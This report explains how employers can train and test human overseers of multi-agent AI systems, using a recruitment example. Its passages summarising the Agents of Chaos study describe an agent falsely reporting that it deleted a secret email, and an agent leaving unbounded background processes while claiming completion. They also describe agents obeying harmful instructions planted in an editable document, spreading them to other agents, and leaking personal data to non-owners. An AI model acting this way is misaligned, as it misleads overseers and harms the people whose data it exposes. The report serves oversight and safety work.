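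Even unrelated models fail together if both receive only the parsed fields. When the parser drops a date, neither model sees it, so their misses are almost perfectly correlated.

This is the hardest category to notice because its visible sign is agreement, which most people find reassuring. An overseer who sees two green ticks should ask whether the checkers use related models or the same data. If they do, the ticks count as roughly one opinion, and in an important case the overseer should consult evidence neither checker has seen, such as the original CV. Results from Pitre and colleagues support seeking new evidence over adding opinions. In their tests, giving debating models a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions, while enlarging the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

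### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system's output returns as its input. Suppose the employer updates the criteria file every month using the profiles of people it recently shortlisted. The scoring model then favours applicants who resemble those people, and the applicants it favours shape the next update. If half of the shortlisted people have an unbroken career record at the start, and each update doubles the odds that a shortlisted person has one, the share rises to 67%, 80% and 89% over three months, even though no single decision looks wrong.

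Fast feedback loops are easier to see than slow ones. Hammond and colleagues list feedback as one of the dynamics that can destabilise groups of agents. Their best-known example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading contributed to a sudden plunge in US share prices.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a less expensive example. Six agents had email accounts, file access and lasting memory, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One researcher told two of the agents to respond to each other's messages. The two agents kept exchanging messages for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models process). They also designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, which nobody had requested.

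That experiment followed a false alarm. The owner of one agent had seen two agents writing to each other, panicked and shut one down. It later emerged that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

An overseer who sees repeated messages, rising costs or steadily narrower results should first pause the connection that carries the output back, which is a smaller and more reversible step than shutting down an agent. The overseer should then find out what is triggering each round and check for programs left running. In another of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent asked to monitor a file started two background programs with no end condition, then announced that the setup was complete.

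### Permissions that are harmless only separately

The recruitment agent needs to read applicant records to rank people, and it needs to send email to reject them. An employer might later let it read incoming messages too, so that it can answer questions about interview times. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together they let a stranger email the agent, ask who else is on the shortlist and receive the answer.

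Security engineers call the agent in this situation a confused deputy, meaning a program with extensive rights that uses them on behalf of someone who has fewer. Nannini and colleagues cite a survey of attacks on agents in which Kim and colleagues found that current defences do not stop an agent from doing harm with permissions that its owner legitimately granted. Checking each permission separately would not help, because all of them are valid.

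The number of combinations grows quickly but is manageable for a small system. If the agent connects to four systems and has up to four rights in each (read, write, send and delete), it has at most 16 rights, which form 120 pairs and 560 sets of three. A security specialist could go through the pairs in a day and would dismiss most of them immediately, but an overseer with four minutes per application doesn't have time to do this.

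Shapira and colleagues found that a rule about content can fail to cover everything an agent has permission to do. An agent refused to reveal a sensitive personal number from an email, but when the same person asked for the whole email, it forwarded everything, including the number. The agents also complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests didn't look obviously harmful.

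During live work, an overseer might notice an unfamiliar recipient, an attachment nobody asked for, or data from one system turning up in another. The best first action is to use the agent's account settings to remove its permission to send information out, in this case by email, because telling the agent to stop may not work. This breaks every harmful combination that depends on that permission, while ranking can continue. The overseer should keep the log and call the security specialist before anyone restores the permission.

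### Small changes that accumulate

Someone rewords a prompt template, the provider updates the parser, and the agent's notes grow longer. Each change may be too small to worry about, but people who compare each version only with the previous one will not see how much the system has changed overall.

Suppose the employer investigates any update that moves the average score by more than 2 points out of 100. Ten consecutive updates each lower part-time workers' scores by 1.5 points. No update triggers an investigation, but a part-time worker who would have scored 70 at the start of the year now scores 55 with the same CV. The employer would have caught the decline by comparing each version with a fixed baseline.

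Nannini and colleagues describe harder cases, in which nobody deliberately changes anything. An agent may accumulate memory across sessions that changes how it works, or combine its tools in ways the provider did not anticipate. They recommend saving snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies at set intervals, because without them nobody can distinguish real drift from ordinary variation between runs. They also cite Rath, who found that deterioration in multi-agent systems is measurable but not linear. A system that has drifted only slightly in six months may therefore get much worse in the seventh.

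A single day's cases show almost no sign of drift. An experienced reviewer may feel that the system used to handle part-time work better, and a gradual rise in overrides would be firmer evidence. A reviewer who started last month has neither the memory nor the earlier figures for comparison. Anyone who suspects drift should ask the technician to rerun a fixed set of old applications and compare the scores. If the scores have changed, the employer can return to the last approved configuration while someone looks for the cause. Holding individual cases would help little because the drift affects all of them.

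### Unclear responsibility between suppliers

The parser may come from one company, the scoring model from another and the agent platform from a third, while the employer wrote the criteria file itself. When the applicant who gave no end date complains, each supplier can show that its own product met the contract.

Sometimes the overseer cannot tell which supplier to ask about a fault. Shapira and colleagues describe an agent whose answers on politically sensitive subjects repeatedly broke off with the message "An unknown error occurred". They traced the interruptions to the service of the model provider, a company the agent's users had no direct contact with. A user who saw only the error message could just as easily have blamed the agent software or the network.

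Agents that choose their own tools make this worse. Nannini and colleagues point out that the companies running the databases and online services an agent calls are usually neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers, but the provider cannot sign one in advance with a supplier the agent finds while working.

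In practice, the overseer learns about this risk when a supplier returns a fault report saying the fault is someone else's, or when the log contains a service nobody recognises. The overseer should first contain the harm with the controls the employer already has, such as holding emails or blocking the unfamiliar service, without waiting for the companies to agree on who is responsible. Every supplier at the affected handover should then get the same evidence of what went in, what came out, and when. Someone at the employer has to be responsible for the problem until it is fixed, and the overseer needs to know that person's name before the first incident.

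### Checking the state, not just the report

Most of these first actions end with a message that something has stopped, changed or disappeared. An overseer has to know that the message may be false.

In the clearest case from Shapira and colleagues, someone asked an agent to delete a confidential email. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after some discussion it reset its own email program and reported that the secret was gone. The reset had cut off the agent's access to email but deleted nothing on the server. Its owner then opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. Anyone who read only the agent's account would have concluded that the job was done.

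Unsafe behaviour also spread between agents, at least in part. One agent adopted a set of rules in a document that an outsider could edit. The outsider added harmful instructions, and the agent followed several of them. It also sent the document to other agents without being asked. Nannini and colleagues summarise this as one compromised agent teaching others to bypass safety policies. Their summary is stronger than the original account, which describes the agent sharing the rules and trying to persuade another agent to shut down, but does not report that the other agents adopted the rules.

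Shapira and colleagues presented eleven cases and did not try to estimate how often such failures happen. The researchers were looking for trouble, the software was unreliable, and developers have since released better models. The agents also refused repeated attempts to make them spread malicious messages, and one agent warned another that a researcher was manipulating it. The study therefore gives an overseer no reason to assume that any particular report is false. But it does show that an agent's report of success can be phrased sincerely and still be false, so an overseer cannot tell from the wording whether it is true.

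An agent's report on its work comes from the same component that did the work and depends on the same incomplete information. An agent that cannot see the server's copy of an email, for example, cannot report accurately on whether that copy exists. A log of the agent's own statements is therefore weak evidence, and Nannini and colleagues conclude that audit systems must verify the state of the system independently. Asking a second model to read the log does not fully replace this check. *MAESTRO* compared several models as judges of failed runs and found that they could disagree about the cause even when they had identical information.

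Checking the state means looking at what the action was supposed to change. If the agent reports that it has held all rejections, the overseer should open the mail server's queue. If it reports that it has corrected a score, the overseer should also look at the ranking for the applicant's other vacancy. If it reports that it has deleted a record, someone should search the database, the agent's notes and the search index.

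Nobody can do this for every action with 120 reviews a day, so it makes sense to reserve it for actions the employer cannot undo and for every use of the stop button. The overseer also needs read access to the mail queue and the database. An employer can easily forget to grant this access because the agent's own screen seems to show the same information.

### What an overseer can see in live work

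The seven categories differ greatly in how much a reviewer can detect from the queue. The division below is an inference from the mechanisms, applied to the recruitment system:

| Category | What the overseer can see in live work | What others must analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Errors along a chain | A parsed field that differs from the CV | Error rates at each stage (technician) |
| Mismatched assumptions | Absurd results, especially within one group | The meaning of each value at each handover (developer) |
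| Shared weaknesses | Almost nothing; the checkers agree | How often the checkers miss the same known errors (technician) |
| Feedback loops | Repeated messages or rising volume in a fast loop | Trends over months in a slow loop (technician) |
| Joint permissions | Misuse that has already begun | Combinations of permissions before launch (security specialist) |
| Accumulated changes | A suspicion, or a rise in overrides | Old applications rerun on the current configuration (technician) |
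| Unclear responsibility | Reports that nobody accepts | Contracts and named contacts (manager and legal staff) |

An employer can fairly require a reviewer to know that agreement between two checkers can mislead, and whom to tell about a case that both wrongly passed. Requiring the reviewer to detect correlated misses between the checkers would be unfair, since no single case contains the evidence. The employer can demand more for chain errors and mismatches, because the reviewer can see the evidence whenever the CV is on the screen.

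### What the published taxonomies rest on

Researchers have proposed several classifications of failures in systems with more than one agent, based on very different material. Hammond and colleagues start from the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. They also identify seven risk factors that make these failures more likely, such as unequal information and network effects, and illustrate the scheme with thirteen case studies, some from real events and others from experiments.

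When all the agents work for the employer, miscoordination is probably the most relevant of the three risks. The other two become important when agents belong to different parties, for instance if applicants send their own agents to negotiate with the employer's.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) derives 14 failure modes from 150 traces, which are step-by-step logs of what the agents did. It groups them into poor system design, misalignment between agents and inadequate checking of results. Three annotators reached a high agreement score of 0.88, but on only 15 traces. The labels for a larger collection of 1,642 traces come mainly from a model.

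The four risk categories in *AI Agents Under EU Law* fit an overseer's work most closely. Nannini and colleagues distinguish cascading risks, in which errors pass from agent to agent; emergent risks, in which individually safe agents do harm together; attribution risks, in which the number of providers obscures who is responsible; and temporal risks, in which small changes build up. They propose these categories as a direction for research and did not derive them from data.

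| Source | Categories | Built from | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | 3 failure modes and 7 risk factors | Agents' incentives, with 13 case studies | None reported |
| Cemri and colleagues | 14 failure modes | 150 traces | 0.88 on 15 traces; 0.77 between the model and people |
| Nannini and colleagues | 4 kinds of risk | Legal and technical analysis | None; a proposal |
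| *The Collaboration Tax* | Failures in sharing, requesting and combining information | Failed runs on puzzles | 0.398 among four experts on one dimension |
| Pitre and colleagues | 6 broad categories, 24 narrower ones | 3,211 failed debates | 0.82 for broad and 0.73 for fine categories |

The agreement scores are not directly comparable. The 0.398 is a kappa, which runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Pitre and colleagues' figures measure how much the sets of labels chosen by three annotators overlapped in each of 200 debates. Their sample is by far the largest that people checked in any detail, but the debates were mostly about exam-style questions and coding tasks, and language models did much of the sorting.

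The low score means that four experts could not reliably agree on whether an agent failed to establish the facts it needed, so an examiner should not fail an overseer for putting an incident in the wrong category. It is better to judge whether the overseer noticed the fault and responded sensibly.

These taxonomies classify what systems do wrong, but they do not establish that learning the categories helps a person catch more faults. No regulator or standards body appears to have adopted any of them as a competence syllabus. According to Nannini and colleagues, no EU instrument even contained a risk taxonomy for composed systems as of April 2026.

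An employer therefore has to make its own selection, and can sensibly start with the list of handovers in its system. A fixed chain with no memory and no power to act needs close attention to the first three categories and hardly any to joint permissions. For an agent that reads incoming email, joint permissions should probably come first.

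## Training overseers and testing what they can do

Once an employer knows which risks its overseers must recognise, it has to train them to do so and test whether the training worked. No law or standard prescribes an order for this, but one that suits the oversight task starts with general knowledge of AI, then moves to the specific configuration, faults replayed from logs, and supervised live work. Each stage brings trainees closer to real decisions, and they may act alone only after the final stage, authorisation.

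### Five stages of training

The general stage can be short. An overseer needs to know why a language model can give a confident wrong answer, what automation bias is, and why the same input can produce different outputs. The employer can buy this course ready-made and give it to recruiters and auditors too.

In the second stage, the trainee studies the configuration in use. The five tasks described earlier, such as drawing the data's route and predicting the effects of a stop, form a syllabus. Trainees probably learn more from working with a copy of the system than from slides. For example, someone who halts the agent in the copy and still sees a test email arrive will remember that the mail server has its own queue.

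In the third stage, the employer replays old cases up to the moment before a reviewer acted. The trainee sees the screen the reviewer saw, decides what to do, and only then learns whether anything was wrong and, if so, which component caused it. Most of the replayed cases should be sound, so that the trainee doesn't learn to object to everything.

Logs are an incomplete source of faults because nobody has labelled the ones that earlier reviewers missed. The employer therefore has to invent some, which is easier if the provider has built in the "forced error" mode that AESIA proposes. AESIA wants deployers to use this mode before release and as a training exercise, and to analyse how people respond to the deliberate errors.

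The next stage is supervised live work, in which the trainee reviews real applications but a qualified reviewer makes the decision that counts. The trainee should commit to an answer first, since otherwise they may adopt the supervisor's. Two reviewers with six usable hours each can complete 144 five-minute reviews a day, 24 more than the system sends them. If a supervisor spends an extra five minutes per case comparing notes with the trainee, the spare two hours allow 24 shared cases a day. At the earlier estimate of 64 wrong decisions in 600, two or three of those cases would contain a fault. An employer with only one reviewer has no spare time for this stage.

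To authorise someone, a manager specifies which configuration that person may oversee and which actions they may take alone. A new reviewer might be allowed to correct fields and hold emails but need a colleague's agreement to release a held batch. Authorisation should depend on passing a test, because a person can complete all four earlier stages and still miss most of the faults.

### Whether training reduces automation bias

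Experiments on older kinds of automation give some reason to spend more training time on replayed faults than on general warnings. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Participants whose aid had failed during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than the others did, but still incompletely. The researchers concluded that exposure to failures reduces complacency but may not eliminate it.

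Telling people about the bias has worked less well. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Two-person teams were as likely as individuals to make either mistake, which is discouraging for employers who hope a second reviewer will catch what the first one missed.

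In *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional aircrews. They found no effect from training about automation bias or from display prompts to verify automated information.

Errors of omission are the bigger worry in a composed system, where a typical fault produces a plausible score and no alarm. All three experiments predate language models and took place in simulations, and a null result in a small sample doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But they suggest that an employer needs to test people who have been warned about automation bias, rather than assume the warning worked.

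### How the United States licenses reactor operators

Nuclear power offers a detailed precedent for tying a person's competence to one installation. In the United States, only people individually licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and supervised trainees may operate the controls of a nuclear power reactor. A senior operator's licence also allows its holder to direct other operators. eCFR's *Operators' Licenses*, from the online edition of the federal code, gives these rules (10 CFR Part 55) as they stood in July 2026.

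Applicants take a written examination and an operating test. Both are based partly on a systematic analysis of what operators do at that plant, and partly on the plant's procedures and incident reports. Before applying, a trainee must perform at least five significant control manipulations that affect the reactor's reactivity or power level, either at the plant or on a simulator of it.

The written examination samples 14 subjects, including reactor theory, core design, emergency procedures, and the signals, interlocks and failure modes of the plant's safety systems. Senior operators have seven more subjects, such as judging the plant's condition and choosing the right procedure for it. Theory used to have a separate examination, but NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) reports that the regulator now tests general fundamentals within each site's own examination.

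In the operating test, the applicant must perform actions as well as explain them. The test samples from a list of 13 items, including recognising and responding to alarms, controlling the plant in an emergency, and working as part of the control-room team. One part is a walk through the plant, and the other usually takes place on a simulator that models the control room and lets the applicant use the plant's actual procedures.

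The simulator must continue to match the plant. Its owner must test its performance for as long as it is in use, correct any discrepancies, and let the NRC review any uncorrected failures before an operating test. If trainees use it for their five control manipulations, it must also model the reactor's most recent fuel load.

According to eCFR, a reactor operator's licence normally covers a single facility, and only the controls it names. It expires after six years, or as soon as the holder stops working for the plant's owner. To keep the licence active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work, including a full tour of the plant and all the shift handover procedures, before working alone again.

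Operators also requalify continuously, in cycles of up to two years, with a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. The rules list 27 manoeuvres and malfunctions, and operators practise those that apply to their plant. Twelve are practised every year, including loss of coolant and loss of electrical power, and the rest every two years. One of the two-yearly items, the malfunction of an automatic control system that affects reactivity, is close to what an AI overseer faces.

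The plant's owner may write both initial tests and grade the written one, but the NRC must approve the tests first and can choose to do this work itself. NRC (1998) said it would independently conduct and grade the simulator and walk-through tests, which it considered the most performance-based part of the process.

These rules may become looser. Hale (2026), in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, reports that the NRC has proposed more flexibility in licensing control-room staff, as part of a broad effort to remove outdated requirements. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* lists Part 55 among the affected regulations. Part 55 is a set of rules, so it contains no evidence that operators licensed under it make fewer mistakes than they otherwise would.

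### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea to borrow from operator licensing is that a licence covers only one facility. A reviewer who has proved competent on a provider's recruitment system may not be competent on its credit-scoring system, which has different handovers and a different stop procedure. The requirement for minimum practice also applies. A head of recruitment who covers the review queue only when someone is ill is like an operator whose licence has become inactive, and should work under supervision before reviewing alone. Employers can also schedule practice in handling rare failures, because these don't occur often enough in ordinary work.

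Simulation is much cheaper for the recruitment employer than for the plant's owner, who has to build a replica of a control room. The employer can run a second copy of its software with fictional applicants. The copy still needs checking against the original, because it may call an outside service that has since changed or lack a permission that the live agent has.

The biggest difference is that a reactor's pipes and pumps stay in place, and engineers understand the physics well enough to list the main accident sequences and model each one. The recruitment provider can replace the scoring model overnight, and nobody could be confident that a list of 27 malfunctions covered the important ones. Language models can also respond differently to the same input, so two candidates might face tests of unequal difficulty. The employer can avoid this by using recorded outputs to test whether people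 notice faults, and the running copy only to test whether they can stop them.

Reactor operators have alarms that warn them of known problems. Most failures of composed AI systems trigger no alarm, so a test for overseers has to put more weight on noticing problems than a test for reactor operators does. No public body licenses AI overseers, so employers have to test their own staff or pay someone else to do it.

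### Checklists or experiments

Examining every overseer as thoroughly as reactor operators are examined would be excessive for most employers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of options. At one end, an auditor works through a checklist with items such as "There is a stop button" or a statement that the overseer has received adequate training. At the other, researchers watch overseers monitor a system for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

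The case for checklists is mostly practical. Auditors already know how to use them, small firms can afford them, and two auditors who look for the same stop button will probably agree on whether it exists. But an organisation can satisfy every item on a checklist while its overseers miss most of the faults. Langer and colleagues add that nobody can write a complete list, because requirements can always become more specific. For example, a checklist might cover whether the overseer has had training, then what skills they need, then how long they may work without a break.

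Empirical testing produces direct evidence of whether oversight works. It can also compare two versions of a screen or a work schedule, which may show how to improve oversight. But testing is expensive, because an employer needs people who can design and interpret the studies. A good result in one setting also may not hold in another, since monitoring an autonomous vehicle takes sustained attention, while hiring may call for training in ethical reasoning. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a system update or a change of staff.

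Neither method works for questions that have no agreed answer. An examiner can check whether a date was misread, but competing definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, so two competent people might disagree about whether a score is unfair. Vague standards also let an organisation justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical testing, for example by adding tests where a checklist gives unclear results. This saves money, but it would miss the worst case for an employer, which is a checklist result that is clear but wrong. A "yes" beside "the overseer has received adequate training" would not trigger a test, even if the training was inadequate.

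It seems better to use a checklist for facts about the workplace and a test for anything a person has to do. The checklist would cover things like whether the original CV appears on the screen, whether the reviewer has permission to hold emails, and whether there are enough hours for the queue. The employer should complete it first, because a test is wasted on someone whose screen doesn't show the evidence. Their position paper has no data, so neither their suggestion nor this division has experimental support.

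### A test for the recruitment overseer

The test below uses a copy of the recruitment system that runs the current configuration and can email only test addresses. The test assumes the employer has added the two automated checkers discussed earlier. For the first three risk categories, the examiner hides faults among ordinary cases in the queue. The other four are rarely visible in a single application, so the examiner stages each one as an incident.

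| Risk category | Example of a seeded fault | Form | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors along a chain | The parser reads 2019 as 2009 | 10 cases in the queue | Hold the case, correct the date and rerun the score |
| Mismatched assumptions | The scoring model swaps the day and the month | 10 cases in the queue | Hold the affected group and report how each component reads the date |
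| Shared weaknesses | Both checkers approve a score that omits a whole job | 9 cases in the queue | Open the CV and override the score |
| Feedback loops | The agent and an applicant's automatic reply keep answering each other | Incident | Pause the connection between them and find the trigger |
| Joint permissions | The agent sends a shortlist to an outsider who asked for it | Incident | Remove its permission to send, keep the log and call the security specialist |
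| Accumulated changes | A chart shows overrides for part-time workers rising for four months | Incident | Ask the technician to rerun a fixed set of old applications |
| Unclear responsibility | Two suppliers reject the same fault report | Incident | Contain the harm, send both the same evidence and tell the person responsible |

The faults within a row should vary. Ten misread years would test only one habit, so some of the chain errors might instead involve a dropped qualification or an employer's name in the wrong field.

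The queue part contains 288 cases, which is four full shifts of 72 reviews each. Of these cases, 29 are faulty, or about one in ten, which is close to the earlier estimate for the whole system. The examiner should spread the faults over entire shifts, with several in the late afternoon, because overseers also have to review cases when they are tired.

### Why 29 faults

An employer who wants to be 95% confident that an overseer finds at least 90% of faults can test them on 29 faults and require a perfect score. Someone below the 90% standard has at most a 0.9ⁿ chance of finding all *n* faults, which is 5.2% for 28 faults and 4.7% for 29.

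One slip is a harsh reason to fail somebody, so the employer may prefer to allow a single miss. The chance that a borderline person misses none or one is:

0.9ⁿ + n × 0.1 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

An overseer who catches 90% of faults has a 4.8% chance of missing no more than one in a test with 46 faults, which is the smallest number that brings this chance below 5%. If the test allows two misses, it needs 61 faults. At one fault in every ten cases, a test with 46 faults would need about 460 cases and more than six shifts.

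Both versions fail many good people:

| Share of faults the person really finds | Chance of finding all 29 | Chance of missing at most 1 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 23% | 32% |
| 99% | 75% | 92% |

An overseer who finds 95% of faults comfortably meets the standard but would still fail the shorter test three times out of four. The employer therefore shouldn't treat a fail as proof of incompetence. If it can't risk rejecting good candidates, it should use a longer test or accept a weaker claim. For example, finding all the faults in a 14-fault test supports the claim that a person finds at least 80% of faults.

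The calculation assumes that the faults are independent, so that missing one does not change the chance of missing another, but real faults come in families of related faults. Suppose the test has 30 faults in six families of five, and the correlation within each family is 0.3. By the formula used earlier for correlated judgements, each family is equivalent to about 2.3 independent faults, and the whole test to roughly 14. A perfect score would then support a claim of about 80% rather than 90%.

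The test also assumes that the seeded faults are representative of those in real work. If the examiner chooses only easy faults, the result applies only to easy faults. Nobody can fully satisfy this assumption for a composed system, because nobody has a complete list of its faults to sample from. The employer can make the seeded faults more representative by drawing some from past incidents and having someone other than the trainer invent the rest.

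An overall result also does not carry over to each category. Finding all ten chain errors shows, with 95% confidence, only that the person finds more than about 74% of such errors. Showing a 90% detection rate separately for three categories would take 87 faults. The four incidents are not part of this calculation, because one success in each shows that the person can do it but not how reliably.

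### False alarms

A candidate could find all 29 faults by objecting to all 288 cases, so the examiner has to count false alarms as well. Two candidates might each find 90% of the faults, while one wrongly objects to 10% of the sound cases and the other to 40%. Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure of *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", which expresses how well someone tells faulty cases from sound ones:

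d′ = z(share of faults found) − z(share of sound cases wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 1.28 for 90%, −1.28 for 10%, and −0.25 for 40%.

| Candidate | Faults found | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 1.28 + 1.28 ≈ 2.6 |
| Second | 90% | 40% | 1.28 + 0.25 ≈ 1.5 |

A person who guesses has a d′ of zero. The second candidate finds 90% of the faults mainly because they object so often. If they cut their false alarms to 10% at the same sensitivity, they would find only about 60% of the faults. Training them to object less often would make things worse, because their weakness is in telling faulty cases from sound ones.

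In live work, about 107 of the 120 daily reviews concern sound cases. The first candidate would raise about 11 false alarms a day and the second about 43. If each false alarm takes five extra minutes to resolve, the second candidate's would take more than three and a half hours a day.

The formula assumes that a person's suspicion follows two normal curves of equal width, one for sound cases and one for faulty ones, and a test of this size gives only a rough estimate. It also can't be used for perfect scores, because z is infinite at 100%. Examiners usually solve this by counting half a miss, which turns 29 out of 29 into 98%. The simplest rule for the employer is a separate limit on false alarms, such as 13 among the 259 sound cases, or 5%.

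### Rare faults

Even a good overseer's alarms are mostly false when the fault is rare. Imagine that the parser occasionally mixes two applicants' CVs, which affects one case in 500. An overseer who finds 90% of these mix-ups and wrongly suspects one in 5% of the other cases would produce the following results, on average, for every 500 cases:

- 0.9 correct alarms (1 × 0.9);
- about 25 false alarms (499 × 0.05).

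Only about one alarm in 29 is real. With 120 reviews a day, the overseer would raise about six alarms every day and be right roughly once a week. Colleagues might easily conclude that the overseer is bad at the job, and the overseer might decide that looking for mix-ups is a waste of time.

The same person would look far better in a test where half the cases contained the fault, because 95% of their alarms would be correct. The employer should therefore never assume that the share of correct alarms in a test will hold in real work. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are more likely to hold, although they may change too.

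A second check raises the share of alarms that are real. If it also finds 90% of mix-ups and wrongly confirms 5% of sound cases, and its mistakes are independent of the overseer's, about two in five of the alarms it confirms will be real. One such check, comparing the name on each page of the CV, might take ten seconds. The employer can teach overseers that such checks exist and to use them before stopping anything, and can test them on both.

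### Time, the right component and the right person

Noticing a fault prevents harm only if the overseer acts in time. The examiner should measure the time from the first visible sign of the fault to the moment the harmful process stops. This includes the time spent noticing the fault, choosing a control and waiting for it to work.

The examiner should count how many trials finish in time, because an average can hide a late one. An overseer who takes 4, 5, 6, 7 and 18 minutes to hold the emails in five trials averages 8 minutes, which is within a ten-minute window, but in the fifth trial the first rejections left before the overseer acted. Five successes in five trials show with 95% confidence only that the person succeeds more than about 55% of the time, so if a late stop would have serious consequences, lengthening the window is more useful than running a few more trials.

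To test whether a person stops the right component, the examiner can stage an incident in which halting the faulty one is not enough. For example, the scoring model produces absurd results after the agent has handed forty rejections to the mail server. The overseer should hold the mail queue first, then deal with the scoring model, then check that the emails are still in the queue.

In a second version, the agent reports that it has cancelled the emails when it hasn't, and a candidate who accepts the report fails. In a third, a single CV has a wrong date and the rest of the system works normally. A candidate who shuts everything down prevents the harm but delays hundreds of other applicants, so the examiner should also record unnecessary stops.

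Escalation needs its own exercise because people who diagnose a fault well may describe it badly. The overseer should report the case numbers, what one component passed on and how the next one interpreted it, when the fault began, and what they have already stopped. The examiner can give the report to a developer who hasn't seen the incident and ask them to find the fault from it. The examiner should sometimes make the first contact unavailable to see whether the candidate tries the deputy or waits. Other cases should need no escalation, because a developer who is called about every blank field will soon stop answering.

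### How tests go wrong

If every candidate gets the same 29 faults, later candidates may hear about them from earlier ones and score perfectly without any skill. Under Part 55, a test is compromised by any activity that affects its fair and consistent administration, or would have done so if nobody had noticed, regardless of intent. A colleague's friendly hint is therefore enough. The employer can reduce the damage by using a larger pool of faults. If the examiner draws 29 at random from a pool of 290, someone who has memorised an earlier set will recognise about three of them. With a pool of 58, they would recognise about half.

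Faults are also usually far more common in a test than in the job. The queue test matches the system's overall error rate, but it can't match the natural rate of a fault that affects one case in 500. At that rate, a reviewer would need 14,500 reviews, or about 200 shifts, to see 29 such faults. Examiners therefore have to concentrate rare faults, but a person who has just found two mix-ups will look for a third, while they might not look for one after 300 clean cases. An occasional shift with only one or two seeded faults has too few to estimate the percentage a person catches, but it may reveal someone whose attention lapses when nothing goes wrong.

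Reviewers who know they are being tested will try harder. They may open every CV during the test and almost none the following week. The employer can easily check for this in the logs. If a reviewer opened the CV in 98% of test cases but only 60% of ordinary ones, the test result doesn't reflect how the reviewer normally works.

Secret tests during live work would give more realistic results, but AESIA advises against forced errors in that setting. A fictional applicant is less dangerous than a false result for a real patient, but could still push a real person down the ranking. An employer that uses fictional applicants should have the orchestrator remove them before ranking, whatever the reviewer decides. It should also tell reviewers that such cases exist, but not when they will appear.

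The pass mark is probably the easiest part of the test to corrupt. Suppose the head of recruitment has one reviewer, needs two, and decides that finding 26 faults out of 29 is good enough because it is about 90%. A person who finds only 80% of faults would pass about one time in seven, compared with about one time in 650 if the employer required a perfect score. This can happen without bad faith, because the manager sees the vacancy every day but doesn't see the missed faults.

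Unlimited retakes have a similar effect. A borderline candidate has a 4.7% chance of a perfect score on each attempt, and a 21% chance of at least one perfect score in five attempts. The NRC makes applicants wait two months to reapply after a first failure, six months after a second, and two years after each further one, and they must describe the extra training they have had since failing. An employer could use shorter waits, but should count every attempt, require new training before each retake, and test with new faults each time.

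The NRC has the final say and doesn't need the operator, which suggests a remedy for the pass mark as well. A recruitment employer could ask its audit department, another firm in the same industry or an outside examiner to set the pass mark before anyone sits the test. The head of recruitment could still propose faults, since few people know the work better, but should have no say in whether 26 is enough.

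## Recording competence and keeping it valid as the system changes

A reviewer who finds all 29 seeded faults has shown that they can find such faults in one configuration over four shifts. An employer that wants to rely on that result six months later needs a record of what the test covered and a way to notice when the system or the reviewer has changed too much for the result to still apply. Only the companies that built the components can supply some of the facts for that record.

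### The documents behind the record

The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write two sets of documents, of which the technical documentation is the fuller. According to the European Commission's online copy of *Annex IV*, this documentation must explain how the software components "build on or feed into each other" and cover third-party models and tools, versions, and changes the provider has planned. An overseer who had all this could answer most of the architecture questions in the knowledge test.

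The overseer will probably never see the technical documentation. Under Article 11, which the European Parliament and Council amended in July 2026, it is written for national authorities and the outside bodies that assess systems before sale. The deployer receives the instructions for use, and the European Commission's *Article 13* gives their minimum contents.

| What the overseer needs | Technical documentation | Instructions for use |
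|---|---|---|
| How components feed into each other | Yes | Not listed |
| Third-party models and tools | Where relevant | Not listed |
| Expected accuracy and what affects it | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy for particular groups | Yes | When appropriate |
| Changes planned in advance | Where applicable | If any |
| Oversight measures | Yes | Yes |
| How to collect and interpret the logs | Only as part of the instructions | Where relevant |
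| The competence an overseer must have | Not listed | Not listed |

A deployer could argue that the first row belongs in the instructions anyway, because the instructions must help the deployer interpret the output, and nobody can interpret a score of 31 without knowing that the model never received the CV. That argument is worth raising before signing the contract, but it is safer to have the contract require the provider to supply a diagram of the components, a list of versions and advance notice of changes.

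According to VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a coming European standard will fill the last row by putting competency requirements for the deployer's designated people in the instructions for use. VDE wrote in February and named EN 18229-1, which then covered logging, transparency and oversight together. Oversight has since moved to prEN 18229-3. VDE may be right, because the table of contents that DIN published for that draft includes a clause called "Instructions for use". But the table of contents doesn't confirm it, since the only competency heading is still the one for biometric reviewers. Even if the final standard does what VDE expects, the provider can describe only the product it sells, not the criteria file the employer wrote or the tool the employer added in spring.

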